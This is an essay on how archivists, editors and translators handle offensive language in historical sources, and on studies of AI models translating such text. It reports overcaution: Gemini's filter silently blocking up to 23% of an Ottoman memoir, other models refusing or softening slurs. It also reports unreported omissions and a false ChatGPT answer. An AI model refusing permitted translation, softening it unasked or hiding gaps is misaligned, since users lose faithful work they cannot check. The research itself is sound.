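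Foisy-Geoffroy (2019), writing for other archivists in *Between duty to remember and imperatives of reconciliation*, describes the procedure's limits. Staff do not review the existing catalogue systematically, and they do not change the official names of organizations, the titles of publications and laws, or official designations in Canada's Indian Act. Readers will therefore find revised and unrevised titles side by side. Library and Archives Canada also warns, in *Titles for descriptions of Indigenous-related archival content*, that naming conventions change often and that its new titles may already be out of date.

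Brackets are not enough for a finding aid, which can run to many pages. The *Reparative description workflow* from Harvard's Center for the History of Medicine has thirteen steps, and much of it concerns the old version. The archivist logs the job and, if the rewriting is extensive, asks a colleague to review it. The archivist then saves the old finding aid as a PDF, adds a red-bordered box explaining that it is outdated and where to find the current one, and publishes that copy online before editing the live description. Finally, the archivist adds a note stating who made the revision, which fields they changed, the month and the main purpose, with a link to the old version.

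At Harvard's Schlesinger Library, a note can be the only record of a small change, as the library's *Examples of documenting inclusive and reparative work* shows. In January 2023 Laura Peimer replaced "transvestite" with "crossdresser" in the finding aid to Sybil Holiday's papers. The note gives both words and the subject headings Peimer removed and added, so anyone could use it to reverse the edit. For larger revisions the library keeps the old finding aid but shows it only on request, so readers have to know to ask for it.

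Reparative description can also make a collection look worse than the old catalogue did. Wilfrid Laurier University's *Guidelines for Reparative and Inclusive Description* tells staff to name racism directly. It offers as a model a Canadian public library's description of the singer May Irwin, which mentions blackface and concludes that her musical records "constitute hate speech". The guidelines also tell staff not to aim for an "objective" voice, whereas the British archive wants its descriptions "guided by objectivity". The British rule seems safer for a reader who has not seen the material, because "hate speech" is a judgement about the contents, while "minstrel songs in blackface" is a description the reader can check by opening the folder.

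Not every archive works this way, and those that do have started with race and Indigenous peoples. New York City's archive finished its own manual only in spring 2025, according to For the Record's *NYC Commission on Human Rights, project update*. *Down Syndrome in the Archives* (2025) surveys more than two hundred American finding aids for old terms for the condition and examines whether archivists have neglected disability. AI tools can flag likely terms, but a person still has to decide whose word each one was.

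### Notices and Indigenous protocols

Some institutions put a single notice on their whole catalogue. By September 2021 the US National Archives had a banner about potentially harmful language on its online catalogue. Snopes' *Did National Archives Put ‘Harmful Language’ Alert on US Constitution?* describes how social media users asked why the government might consider the country's founding documents harmful. The agency replied that the alert appeared at the top of every catalogue page and was not about any specific record. The reply was fair, but it also shows the flaw in such a banner, which gives readers no information about any particular record.

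The agency's list of preferred terms for reparative description seems to have disappeared from its website in February 2025, when federal agencies were removing diversity material. That does not show whether the banner is still in place.

A specific notice is more useful because it tells readers who objects and lets them ask why. The First Archivist Circle's *Protocols for Native American Archival Materials* (2007) suggests stating that a named tribe finds the information in a work "inaccurate or disrespectful" and giving a contact for anyone who wants to learn more. The Protocols came out of a 2006 meeting of nineteen archivists, librarians, curators and scholars, with representatives of fifteen Indigenous communities. They let an archive either explain a derogatory word in an old title or replace it. Replacement goes further than the Canadian procedure because the Protocols do not call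 for printing the old word alongside the new one.

Much of the document concerns material that isn't offensive but that a community may not want outsiders to see or hear at all, such as records of ceremonies, burials or sacred songs. In 1991 Northern Arizona University's library agreed with the Hopi Tribe not to reproduce sensitive ceremonial images or put them online without written permission, though visitors could still see them in person. The First Archivist Circle adds that some items, such as a photograph of a sacred ceremony, should not be preserved forever. Archivists who believe in open access may find that hard to accept. The counterargument is that archives already hold classified papers and papers that stay closed until a certain date.

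The Society of American Archivists (2018) endorsed the Protocols for Native American Archival Materials after declining to do so in 2008 and 2012, and apologized for the delay. In August 2025 it approved a standard on returning archival material to Indigenous communities, *Principles in Indigenous Archival Repatriation* by Baxter, Begay and colleagues (2025). Neither document justifies softening a source's language. If a song is secret, translating it does harm by disclosing it, and a milder translation adds errors without reducing that harm.

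### What transcribers do with slurs

People who publish transcriptions have to decide how to handle offensive language in the source itself. *How to Handle Racial or Ethnic Slurs & Offensive Language* (Brumfield, 2020) describes what projects on the transcription platform FromThePage and elsewhere were doing. Brumfield looked into this after colleagues received a complaint about ethnic slurs in material they had transcribed.

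Edward Cotham, who edited the notebook of a Civil War marine named Henry Gusley, replaces slurs with bracketed words such as "[Negroes]" or "[Italians]". In the preface, Cotham explains this practice and discusses how Gusley's views on race and emancipation changed. The brackets show where Cotham replaced a word but not what Gusley wrote, so a reader who wanted to trace those changes through Gusley's word choice would have to trust Cotham's account.

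The Civil War Governors of Kentucky project keeps slurs exactly as written, along with the writers' spelling and capitals. Its editors told FromThePage that they did not want to perpetuate violent language, but they wanted people to be able to find the communities in the documents. They also worried that cleaning up the words of nasty people would make those people look less nasty.

Brumfield suggests that editors treat slurs the way they treat the rest of the text. An editor who already modernizes spelling and expands abbreviations can replace a slur with an acceptable word in brackets and document the practice. One who transcribes letter for letter should keep the slurs, add context, and put warnings on particular documents. Unlike correcting a soldier's spelling, however, replacing his slurs changes how he seems to regard other people.

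A search of FromThePage also found that the most notorious slur for Black people appears verbatim most often in the papers of the civil rights leader Julian Bond and the writers Langston Hughes and James Baldwin. This complicates any blanket rule, because replacing the word everywhere on that platform would mostly mean changing what Black authors wrote.

How much context readers have depends on how they found the source. Visitors to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's collections expect antisemitic writing, but someone browsing European folklore may not expect a long racist rant. Brumfield reports from an Australian project that people who reach a record through a web search are likely to miss explanations on the institution's home page.

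### Do content warnings work?

A *content warning* is a notice, placed before a text, that the text contains offensive or distressing material. The best evidence on its effects is Bridgland, Jones and Bellet's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023), which pools the results of earlier experiments. According to *Trigger warnings*, a National Elf Service summary by three suicide prevention researchers, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet started with 407 articles, removed duplicates, read the remaining 236 abstracts, and ended with twelve studies that met their criteria. In most of these studies, researchers randomly assigned people to see a warning or not, showed them something distressing, and measured the results immediately, in a single session.

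The warnings made no meaningful difference to how people felt about the material once they saw it, but they consistently raised distress briefly while people waited to see it. They did not make people avoid the material, and in some studies the people who saw a warning engaged more with the material. They also did not affect understanding, which some studies measured with multiple-choice questions. Eleven of the twelve studies concluded that warnings were ineffective. Most samples included trauma survivors, so the result can't be explained by testing only people who didn't need a warning. However, nearly all the participants were adults in rich Western countries.

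This evidence applies to some archival notices better than others. Bridgland and colleagues included only warnings that content might stir up memories or emotions connected with past experiences. They excluded general warnings similar to film ratings, which the US National Archives' banner resembles. They also measured feelings, avoidance and understanding of the content, but not whether readers knew whose words they were reading. A note explaining that Luther wrote a passage in 1543, and that the Zurich pastors published a condemnation of another of his books, might be well worth including even if it did nothing to reduce a reader's distress.

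Defenders of warnings also reply that warnings are a matter of consent and respect, because people are entitled to decide what they read, whatever the decision does to their mood. *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) analysed answers from 198 students in Germany. It found that 83% wanted warnings before potentially upsetting material, although 60% expected a warning to make them feel worse in advance. These answers can be consistent, though the researchers call them "perhaps paradoxical". Most patients want to know that an injection is coming, and few of them think that knowing makes it hurt less. However, some of the demand rests on a mistaken belief, since 48% thought that a warning would lead them to avoid the material.

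Few people seem to opt out when given the choice. In *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* (2021), Kimble, Flack and colleagues gave 355 American undergraduates a passage describing physical and sexual assault, and more than 96% read it even though they could have read a harmless one instead. Students in a study may, however, feel that they ought to read what the researchers hand them. The result is reassuring for anyone who fears that most readers will opt out if they can. It does little to weaken the consent argument, because an alternative can be worth offering even if hardly anyone takes it.

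The strongest case for warnings as a means of consent comes from Australia. Some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people believe they should not see the names or images of people who have died. A warning lets them observe that prohibition, a benefit that an experiment measuring only distress would not detect.

### When somebody changes the text

Notices and brackets leave the source intact, but some editions change its wording. In 2011 NewSouth Books, a small Alabama publisher, issued *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* with "slave" in place of the slur for Black people that Mark Twain's characters use more than two hundred times. The editor, the Twain scholar Alan Gribben, explained the change in an introduction. Teachers had told him that they wanted to teach the novel but no longer felt able to. This is a serious defence, because hearing a teacher read the slur aloud two hundred times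 is hard on a Black child, and a pupil who never opens the book learns nothing from its unaltered text. Editions with Twain's wording were still easy to buy.

But replacing the slur with "slave" changes the meaning, because "slave" describes a legal status while the slur expresses contempt for a race. Early in the novel, Huck's drunken father rages about a Black professor from Ohio, a free man who can vote at home. He uses the slur for the professor too, which shows that freedom and learning make no difference to men like Huck's father. Calling the professor a "slave" would be false, and no other polite word would convey the father's contempt. An editor who softens the language there removes a period attitude that Twain was exposing.

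In February 2023 *The Daily Telegraph* reported hundreds of changes in recent Puffin editions of Roald Dahl's children's books. Augustus Gloop was now "enormous" instead of "fat", and Matilda no longer read Kipling. In *The Witches*, where the witches hide their bald heads under wigs, the publisher had added a sentence saying that women may wear wigs for many other reasons and that there is nothing wrong with that. Replacing "fat" softens the language. The added sentence goes further and modernizes attitudes, giving the narrator a tolerance that Dahl did not write. A notice on the copyright page mentioned that the publisher regularly reviewed the language, but it did not list the changes, so readers could not tell from the book which sentences were Dahl's.

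Within about a week, Puffin announced that it would also keep the earlier texts in print as a separate "classic" collection. That settled much of the argument, since buyers could now choose. Even the classic *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* differs slightly from the 1964 original, in which the Oompa-Loompas were African pygmies. Dahl rewrote them in the 1970s after criticism. Few people object to that revision, presumably because he made it himself.

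Property deeds are different because people still use them. Many old deeds in California contain clauses banning people of color from owning or living in a house. The clauses have been illegal for decades, but a family buying a house may still find one in its paperwork. State law now requires counties to find and redact them. *LLM Rights Historical Wrongs* describes how Faiz Surani, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton trained a language model to find the clauses in Santa Clara County's deeds. The model searched 5.2 million pages filed between 1850 and 1980 in six days, at an estimated cost of $258. County staff confirmed each clause it found before redacting it.

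The search also produced a history of segregation in the county. The clauses had covered 24,500 lots, about one in four of the county's homes in 1950, and ten developers were responsible for a third of them. Nobody could have compiled this history if clerks had been blacking out the clauses since the 1960s. The researchers had to train their model to reproduce the racist wording as well as detect it, because a model that refused to repeat a clause could not have shown the staff what to redact.

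California's procedure is to record a new copy of the deed with the offensive clause struck out, and that copy governs the property from then on. The older page should survive as a record, but that doesn't guarantee the public can easily consult it. If a county kept only the redacted copies, it would spare home buyers the insult but leave historians without evidence of the original wording.

### What carries over to a model

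Archivists can revise a description freely because the original record is still available. But a reader who doesn't know the record's language can read only the model's translation, so the translation should follow the rule for records and keep what the author wrote. Anything the model adds itself, such as an introduction or a heading, is closer to a catalogue description and can use today's terms. A model could head a passage "Attempted removal of Métis families" and still keep the official's word "trespass" in the translation.

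A model that replaces a slur can easily use the Canadian brackets to give the original word beside the new one, which adds only a few words. This is better than Cotham's brackets, which hide the word Gusley wrote, and much better than Puffin's general notice.

Archivists' practice of keeping old versions is hard to apply to AI translations and summaries. The Center for the History of Medicine can link to its superseded finding aid because there is only one, and everybody saw the same text. A model writes a new text for each request, so two people who submit the same letter may get translations that differ in harshness, and neither will know about the other's. The only copy of each translation may be in the conversation that produced it.

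A model can also write a note like Laura Peimer's, listing the words it changed. Peimer made each change on purpose, so she knew what to list. But a model that softens language by default may not detect its own changes, and may then mistakenly add a note saying the translation is complete. The note is still useful, but somebody has to check it against the source.

Whether a warning makes sense depends on what the user already knows. A historian who submits Luther's tract has chosen to read it, so a paragraph of caution adds nothing. But someone who photographs a great-grandfather's letters because they can't read the handwriting doesn't know what the letters contain. One specific sentence ("the second letter describes a lynching, approvingly") would let them choose whether to read on, which is the choice that defenders of warnings care about.

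Consultation is the hardest practice for a model to copy. The Protocols ask archivists to speak with a community before sharing sensitive material, and to allow years for building trust. A model answering one person in a few seconds can't do that, though its developer could consult communities beforehand about the kinds of material they want handled with care. A model could at least repeat any notice an archive has attached to a record, but the notice will be missing if a user pastes in only the words of a song.

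## Do models refuse or skip offensive historical passages?

Models have refused or skipped offensive historical passages, and in one study the missing text made up nearly a quarter of a book. But most of the measurements come from models that their developers have since replaced, and newer tests rarely use historical sources. Text may be missing because the model declined the request or because a content filter blocked it before the model received it.

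### Osman Agha's memoir

Osman Agha of Timișoara, an Ottoman subject, spent eleven years as a prisoner in Austria during the wars of 1683 to 1699. He finished his memoirs in May 1724, and the only known manuscript is in the British Library. The memoirs describe warfare, beatings, an escape in disguise and several sexual episodes. Osman uses words like "infidel", but he does not call for hatred of any group, so his book is far milder than Luther's tract.

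In *LLMs for Translation* (2025), the Stanford historian Tekgürler had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, translate the memoir into English one sentence at a time. Gemini returned no translation for 208 of the 755 Ottoman sentences. Models sometimes fail for no clear reason, so Tekgürler sent those 208 again, and Gemini translated 34 of them. The remaining 174, or 23% of the total, stayed blank.

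Ottoman Turkish is a dead language with few digital resources, and that, rather than the story, might have triggered the filter. Tekgürler therefore repeated the test with a 1954 German translation. Gemini left 363 of the translation's 1,699 sentences untranslated on the first pass and 328 (19%) after the second. The study's abstract gives a range of 14% to 23%, but the lowest figure in the body is 19%, and Tekgürler does not explain the difference.

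The similar results suggest that the content was the main cause. The small gap between 23% and 19% may mean nothing, because the Ottoman text has about half as many sentences as the German one. The Ottoman sentences are longer, so each was more likely to contain something the filter would block.

Google's filter scored every sentence in four categories, and one sentence could trigger several. These totals are the sums of Tekgürler's counts for each combination of categories.

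| Category | Ottoman (174 blocked sentences) | German (327 blocked sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 130 | 184 |
| Hate speech | 58 | 74 |
| Sexually explicit | 50 | 138 |
| Dangerous content | 41 | 79 |

The German column covers 327 sentences because one of the 328 came back blank without triggering any category.

Hate speech was almost never the only reason for a block (seven German sentences and no Ottoman ones). Harassment was the most common reason. Google's current *Safety settings* documentation defines harassment as abusive or threatening content, or content meant to "bully, torment, or ridicule". Osman's memoir of his imprisonment contains plenty of this because his captors threatened and tormented him. The filter may have detected the abuse correctly and still blocked the victim's account of it.

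The sentences an English reader would have lost also clustered in the most eventful parts of the book. Blocks for a combination of hate speech, dangerous content and harassment were most common near the beginning, where the Austrians capture Osman, and near the end, where he escapes. Blocks for sexual content fell mainly in the chapters about his relationship with an Austrian noblewoman.

### The blacksmith and the murdered Muslims

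In one blocked sentence, a captor finishes beating Osman and has some Croatians take him to a blacksmith's workshop, where he is shackled before going to jail. It was the only sentence in the Ottoman text to trigger all four categories, including sexually explicit content, although it contains nothing sexual.

Tekgürler traces the mistake to the word *kerhâne*, which meant a workplace in Ottoman Turkish but means a brothel in modern Turkish. Osman wrote *temürcü kerhânesi*, a blacksmith's workplace. No sentence in the German version triggered all four categories. This fits the explanation, because a German translator had no reason to choose a word that might mean a brothel.

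When Tekgürler turned the adjustable filter off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge". The model could infer the meaning from the neighboring word, but the filter had kept it from receiving the sentence. Other words whose meaning has shifted, such as Luther's *Weib*, could cause the same problem.

Tekgürler's other main example describes Austrian soldiers robbing and killing Muslims. Osman writes that the officers tried to stop them and that he saw some officers shoot a few of their own men, but that the other soldiers carried on. The filter blocked the sentence even though it rated the severity low, at 0.357 for hate speech and 0.282 for harassment, with more than 60% confidence in each rating. This matches the rule in Google's current documentation that the filter acts on the probability that content is unsafe, regardless of severity, so it can block a mild sentence and allow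 a more severe one.

Tekgürler objects that Osman tells this story from the victims' side, so blocking it silences them further. The same filter could block the testimony of people fleeing a current war, which a court or an aid agency needs in full. The block would also have been unfair to the Austrians, because a reader missing only this sentence would not learn that some officers had killed their own men to stop the murders.

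Tekgürler also found that turning off the adjustable filter did not unblock sexual content involving a minor, or a short test statement in which a minor reported being assaulted. Google still does not let customers turn off its child-safety protections. Few people would want it to, but the same protections could block a lawyer from translating a child's testimony.

In a separate comparison, Tekgürler measured how closely the output of Gemini 1.5 and ten other systems matched a published English translation. Gemini came second on BLEU, a standard score based on shared words and phrases. A good average score therefore did not show that the translation was complete.

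### How often models refuse ordinary translations

On ordinary modern text, the rates are much lower. In March 2024, Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (*MultiSlav*, 2025) had two commercial models translate 997 general-interest sentences in every direction between English, Czech, Polish, Slovak and Slovene. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 returned 109 empty responses (0.55%) and Google's PaLM-2 returned 23 (0.12%). The team read all the skipped sentences and found that they touched on subjects such as racial stereotypes, sex, killing, drugs and explosives. Google Translate, which is built only for translation, did not skip any.

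Whether a model translates a passage can depend on the target language. One model translated the English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish, but translating it into Czech triggered the content filter. The English was the same both times, so the filter was probably reacting to the Czech. Two historians who had the same source translated into different languages could each be missing sentences that the other has.

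Models with no separate filter also refuse. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) tested three small open models on translating social media posts, which contain a good deal of swearing. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 3% of simple translation requests, and up to 8% when the prompt added detailed style guidelines, including an instruction to keep profanity. The researchers think the profanity instruction is the likely reason for the increase. If so, a historian who asks a similar model to keep every insult may get more refusals.

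Tower, a model trained specifically for translation, did not show Llama's pattern of refusals, though it also mostly did not follow the guidelines. Google's Gemma 2 tended to soften swear words rather than refuse, so a low refusal rate does not mean that a model keeps offensive language.

Researchers at Meta tested the effect of translation training more directly in *Translate, then Detect* (2025). They had Llama 3.1 8B translate comments from collections of toxic posts in 17 languages, then trained a copy of the model on translation examples and gave it the same comments. The trained copy refused less often in every language. Human reviewers checked a sample of the comments that the original model appeared to have refused and found that the trained copy had produced a valid translation of each one.

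The exact refusal rates are less certain, because a program identified the refusals and sometimes made mistakes. In Levantine Arabic, only 40% of the sampled "refusals" were real. The direction of the effect is still clear, and it suggests that the refusals came from Llama's general training as an assistant. A model can evidently learn to distinguish translating an insult from insulting someone.

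Safeguards can also interfere with other work on painful sources. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) used small Llama models to identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other community violence. It found that the models' safeguards led to "substantial narrative erasure". This result may not carry over to translation, but victims' accounts were again the ones affected, as with Osman's memoir.

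### What has changed in newer models

The filter that blocked Osman's sentences is now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, which Google says are safe enough for most uses without it. A historian who repeated Tekgürler's test today with default settings would probably get many more sentences back. The model itself could still refuse, even if its developer's rules make exceptions for translation.

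Tests show that recent models translate much, but not all, offensive material. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, asked nine models to perform nine everyday tasks, such as translating, summarizing or polishing, on 1,357 harmful texts. They counted harmful outputs as failures because they wanted the models to stop, but someone who needs a faithful rendering would count those outputs as successes.

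Translation produced harmful output more often than any other task, in 51% of cases on average. The rate was 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two newest models tested. A classifier judged the outputs, so the other 39% includes refusals, translations that softened the text, and harmful translations that the classifier missed.

Across the nine tasks, a graphically violent text led to 4.8 harmful outputs on average, compared with 0.9 for a hateful one. If old sources follow the same pattern, models would be more likely to refuse or skip Luther's tract than Osman's battles. But another model wrote all the test texts in modern language, with no author or date to identify them as history, so models might treat a passage labelled "Luther, 1543" quite differently.

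GPT-5's refusals were more visible. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found a marked increase in refusals that cited content policy. In one response, GPT-5 declined to repeat a text verbatim because it contained "derogatory stereotypes about protected groups", and offered a paraphrase without the demeaning language. A user who accepts that offer knows the text has been sanitized, but someone who later receives only the paraphrase may not.

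Refusals can also be very rare. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a model translated 17,495 sentences of African American English into standard English. Its safety filter blocked ten (about 0.06%), mostly for violent insults or sexual content that mentioned minors, and one more came back empty. Most of the sentences were presumably harmless, so the low rate may not hold for a polemic.

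None of these tests settles how the newest models handle a sixteenth-century attack on the Jews. The most recent models Chu and colleagues tested date from late 2025 and already have successors. Repeating Tekgürler's experiment on current models, with both a memoir and a polemic, would cost little and answer the question much better.

An empty answer is also weak evidence of censorship. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) tested several models on transcribing handwritten medieval court cases. Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for two cases and invented text in nine others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to attempt the task. The handwriting is a more likely cause than offensive content. Tekgürler's study is stronger evidence because Google's filter reported a category and a score for nearly every blocked sentence.

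### Why a skipped sentence is harder to notice than a wrong one

Skipped sentences are harder for a careful reader to catch than wrong ones. A wrong sentence may contradict the next paragraph or get a known date wrong, but a skipped one leaves two fluent sentences side by side. If a program left out the blacksmith's workshop, for example, Osman would go from a beating to a prison cell with no mention of shackles. A reader who noticed the jump might well blame the eighteenth-century storyteller.

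Software can hide a refusal from the historian. Google's filter, like Microsoft's, sends the program an error in place of the blocked text. A person using Google's test page sees a message that the content was blocked. But a historian translating a whole book will normally use a script, and programmers often write scripts to continue after an error so that one failure doesn't stop the job. Tekgürler warns that refusals can be "hidden away" this way.

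Software can mistake a refusal for a translation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier, describes a model that was asked to translate harmful text into Swahili and refused in Swahili. The developers' software was searching for English refusal phrases, so it accepted the refusal as a harmless translation.

Gaps can be harder to notice when a model rarely refuses. A reader who discovers that every fifth sentence is missing will stop trusting the translation. At GPT-3.5's refusal rate of 0.55%, a book as long as the German version of Osman's memoir would lose about nine sentences, and few readers would still be checking after hundreds of good ones. Those nine would also tend to be the most violent or hateful in the book, so losing them would change its character more than losing nine sentences at random.

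Historians transcribing the registers of Havana's royal prison have met the same problem. The registers record thousands of prisoners, including women, children and enslaved people, according to the Endangered Archives Programme's *Havana's Royal Prison Logbooks (1836-98)*. Each entry gives details such as the prisoner's name, age, alleged offence and fate, and little other record of many of these people survives.

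*The Machine’s Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a year of reading these books with an AI model. The model reads the nineteenth-century handwriting well, and its typical mistake is to leave something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence, or the short line recording a prisoner's death. Sanjurjo points out that anyone who checks an invented detail will find the error, but people notice an omission only if they look for one. The project therefore has each page read twice, independently.

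A transcription that drops the line about a prisoner's death is still a plausible record. It has a name, an age and a crime, and it suggests that the prisoner served the sentence and left. If many entries lost that line, a historian counting deaths in the prison would get too low a figure and have no reason to doubt it.

Nothing shows that safety training caused these omissions. Second offences and marginal notes are hardly offensive, and a model could miss a note because it is short and sits outside the main text. Sanjurjo says that nobody has properly measured the models' biases on Spanish colonial records. The cause makes no difference to someone reading the transcription, who sees no record of a death whether the model overlooked it or suppressed it.

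Readers usually need prior knowledge to notice that a model has left something out. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. The answer cited a mention of the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, and Waddington confirmed that the entry was real. In a later session, ChatGPT gave the false answer that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. Waddington recognized the error from having seen the entry, but a student who got only the second answer would have had no reason to check the diary.

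## Do models soften offensive language when they translate or paraphrase it?

At least one model softens most offensive sentences when it paraphrases them. The evidence on translation is mixed, since chatbots sometimes keep swear words that professional subtitlers cut. Very few researchers have tested models on old texts.

### Seventy thousand paraphrases

The clearest measurement comes from Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*. They collected 599 expressions from dictionaries of slang and offensive English, with an emphasis on racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic terms. They then took up to 45 sentences containing each expression from a large collection of web pages, for a total of 23,347. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, to paraphrase each sentence three times, without mentioning style or offence in the prompt. Only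 232 of the 70,041 responses were refusals, or about one in 300.

One sentence asks about HIV risk and opens by calling the reader a slur for gay men. All three attempts to paraphrase it drop the slur, beginning instead with "Hello, individual", "Hey, individual" and "Hey there". Two of them also replace the sentence's crude description of oral sex, but the third keeps it.

Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of 1,250 original sentences and one paraphrase of each. Two of them judged each sentence, without knowing whether it was an original or a paraphrase. They used a four-level scale: formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3, slurs and other insults aimed at people) and taboo (4, profanity and obscenity). The scale ranks an obscene joke above a racial slur, so it is better suited to filtering profanity than to historical work. Most of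 Luther's tract would presumably be rated 3.

The researchers summarize the results as an average sensitivity shift. For all the originals at level *c*, it is

Δ(c) = Σ(p − c) / N

where *p* is the level of each paraphrase and *N* is the number of paraphrases. A negative result means that the paraphrases are milder. Suppose the raters put four sentences at level 3 and their paraphrases at 3, 3, 2 and 1. The differences are 0, 0, −1 and −2, which add up to −3, so the average shift is −3/4, or −0.75. Ferrara and colleagues count anything from 0.5 up to 1.5 as a shift of one level, although half the sentences in this example did not move at all.

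| Level of the original | Paraphrases that stayed at that level | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

Nearly 59% of the derogatory sentences came back as informal or polite. Based on the average, about three in ten must have dropped two levels, from derogatory to polite English.

Some ratings would change even if the model had changed nothing, because raters are inconsistent and a sentence at the top of the scale can only move down. But inconsistency alone should produce about as many moves up as down between any two levels, and a statistical test firmly rejected that pattern. Informal sentences could have moved either way, and they also became milder.

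A bigger problem is that the experiment has no human comparison. Paraphrasing a sentence means changing its words, and people might also replace a slur with something milder. The model was also given each sentence alone, with no author, date or reason to preserve the tone. The −0.87 figure comes from one small model, now more than two years old, paraphrasing isolated sentences of modern English, so it is not an estimate of how a current model would translate a sixteenth-century sermon.

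Ferrara and colleagues also had six small open models rate the sentences, and some of the models' ratings showed much less softening than the linguists' did. For the originals that each model itself rated as taboo, the average fall was 0.6 of a level in Qwen 2.5's ratings and 0.7 in OLMo 2's, compared with 1.7 in the linguists'. A similar model, if asked whether a paraphrase has kept the tone of its source, may therefore wrongly answer that it has.

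### Subtitlers against machines

In studies of translation, the human baseline is usually professional subtitles. Subtitlers have little space and little time on screen, and they often work for a company that wants to avoid complaints. Their versions are good evidence of how professionals handle swearing, but a poor guide to faithful translation.

*A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations* covers *The Menu* and *Deadpool & Wolverine*. The Disney+ subtitlers mostly deleted swearing and taboo expressions, while ChatGPT mostly replaced them with Indonesian taboo expressions. Follow-up prompts did little to change ChatGPT's choices. The researchers consider this a weakness because ChatGPT, unlike the subtitlers, did not respect Indonesian norms, but a historian who wanted to know what the characters said would prefer ChatGPT's version.

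*Netflix versus Google Translate* (Al-Darabee, Farghal and Haider, 2025) compared Arabic translations of 110 excrement-related expressions from *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Google Translate toned down 91% of them and omitted 6%, while Netflix's human subtitlers toned down 58% and omitted 15%.

Literary translators have more room than subtitlers. *Woman at Point Zero*, by the Egyptian feminist Nawal El Saadawi, is about a woman awaiting execution for killing a pimp, and its violence and obscenity are part of its protest. *Human, ChatGPT and DeepSeek Translation of Arabic Taboo Expressions* compares Sherif Hetata's 1983 English translation with versions by ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The abstract gives the number of expressions as 20, but parts of the article refer to 50. Hetata scored 99.78%, ChatGPT 98.97% and DeepSeek 98.12% on a standard scheme that deducts points for errors. These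 scores don't separate softening from other mistakes, so the eight expressions the article discusses in detail are more useful.

The table lists these eight alongside the Arabic subtitles. The film counts were calculated from the published percentages, and the novel counts come from the article's comments on each example.

| Text | Translator | Kept | Softened | Omitted | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
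| *The Wolf of Wall Street* (110 expressions) | Netflix | None listed | 64 | 16 | 30 made more explicit |
| | Google Translate | None listed | 100 | 7 | 3 |
| *Woman at Point Zero* (8 expressions) | Hetata | 7 | 0 | 1, in part | 0 |
| | ChatGPT | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 mistranslated |
| | DeepSeek | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 mistranslated |

The narrator mentions that her breasts show through her dress because she has no bra. Hetata omits the detail about the bra, ChatGPT keeps it, and DeepSeek uses the slightly prim "unsupported".

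One of DeepSeek's errors probably wasn't prudery, though it looks like it. Where the Arabic describes a nipple as a dark circle, DeepSeek wrote "In his dream: a dark, circular breast". The article calls the dream a hallucination, but the Arabic words for "nipple" and "his dream" look almost identical without vowel marks, so the model may have misread the word. The blacksmith's workshop in Osman Agha's memoir was a similar case.

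The article marks both models down for softening an insult that a man shouts while hitting a woman. Hetata has "slut, bitch", whereas ChatGPT translated literally and DeepSeek wrote "You wretched woman". But the Arabic quoted in the article means something like "woman, daughter of a...", with a contemptuous word for "woman", and breaks off before the last noun. If El Saadawi also broke off there, Hetata supplied an insult that she had left to the reader's imagination, as Fagles did for Telemachus. In that case DeepSeek is still too mild, but ChatGPT is closer to the original than its score suggests. Researchers who count softened insults first have to decide how harsh the original was, and if they use a published translation as the standard, that translator's choices can affect the count.

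A translation can also change whom an insult targets, even if it keeps the insult's full force. *Sense and Sensitivity*, a thesis on how machine translation systems handle slurs, found that the systems tended to turn gender-neutral terms into terms for men.

### Mark Twain in Arabic

Mark Twain's *The Innocents Abroad* (1869), a comic travel book with a good deal of contempt for the people of the Middle East, is the only one of these sources that isn't modern. Darawsheh (2025) had GPT-4o translate nine passages from it into Arabic for *ChatGPT Recognition and the Translation of Colonial Nuances in The Innocents Abroad*, a master's thesis from Nablus. Each passage was translated three times, with a different prompt each time. The first prompt just asked for a translation, the second added some context, and the third told the model which stereotype or false claim to deal with.

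With the plain prompt, GPT-4o kept Twain's contempt. In its translations, Twain still compares veiled women in Damascus to mummies and describes rags, poverty and dirt as surer signs of Muslim rule than the crescent flag. Darawsheh wants translators to resist colonial writing, so these versions get the lowest marks in the thesis, although they are the best of the three if judged by faithfulness to the source.

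Adding context to the prompt changed a few words. When the prompt said that the readers were Arab Muslims, the output said that the women of Damascus "covered" their faces instead of hiding them. When it said that a Christian tourist was describing Jerusalem, GPT-4o inserted "in the view of this Christian tourist" into the sentence about dirt and Muslim rule. That phrase isn't in Twain's text, and it turns his flat assertion into one man's opinion.

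It is less clear whether another change softened the text. Twain claims that, not many years earlier, Muslims would have "most ruthlessly slaughtered" a Christian they caught in a mosque. When GPT-4o was given context, its verb became "killed", which Darawsheh counts as an improvement because it is less stereotypical. But the adverb also changed, from an Arabic phrase meaning "without mercy" to one meaning "savagely", so the sentence as a whole is hardly milder. Counting softened words would include the change of verb, even though a reader of the Arabic might not notice any softening.

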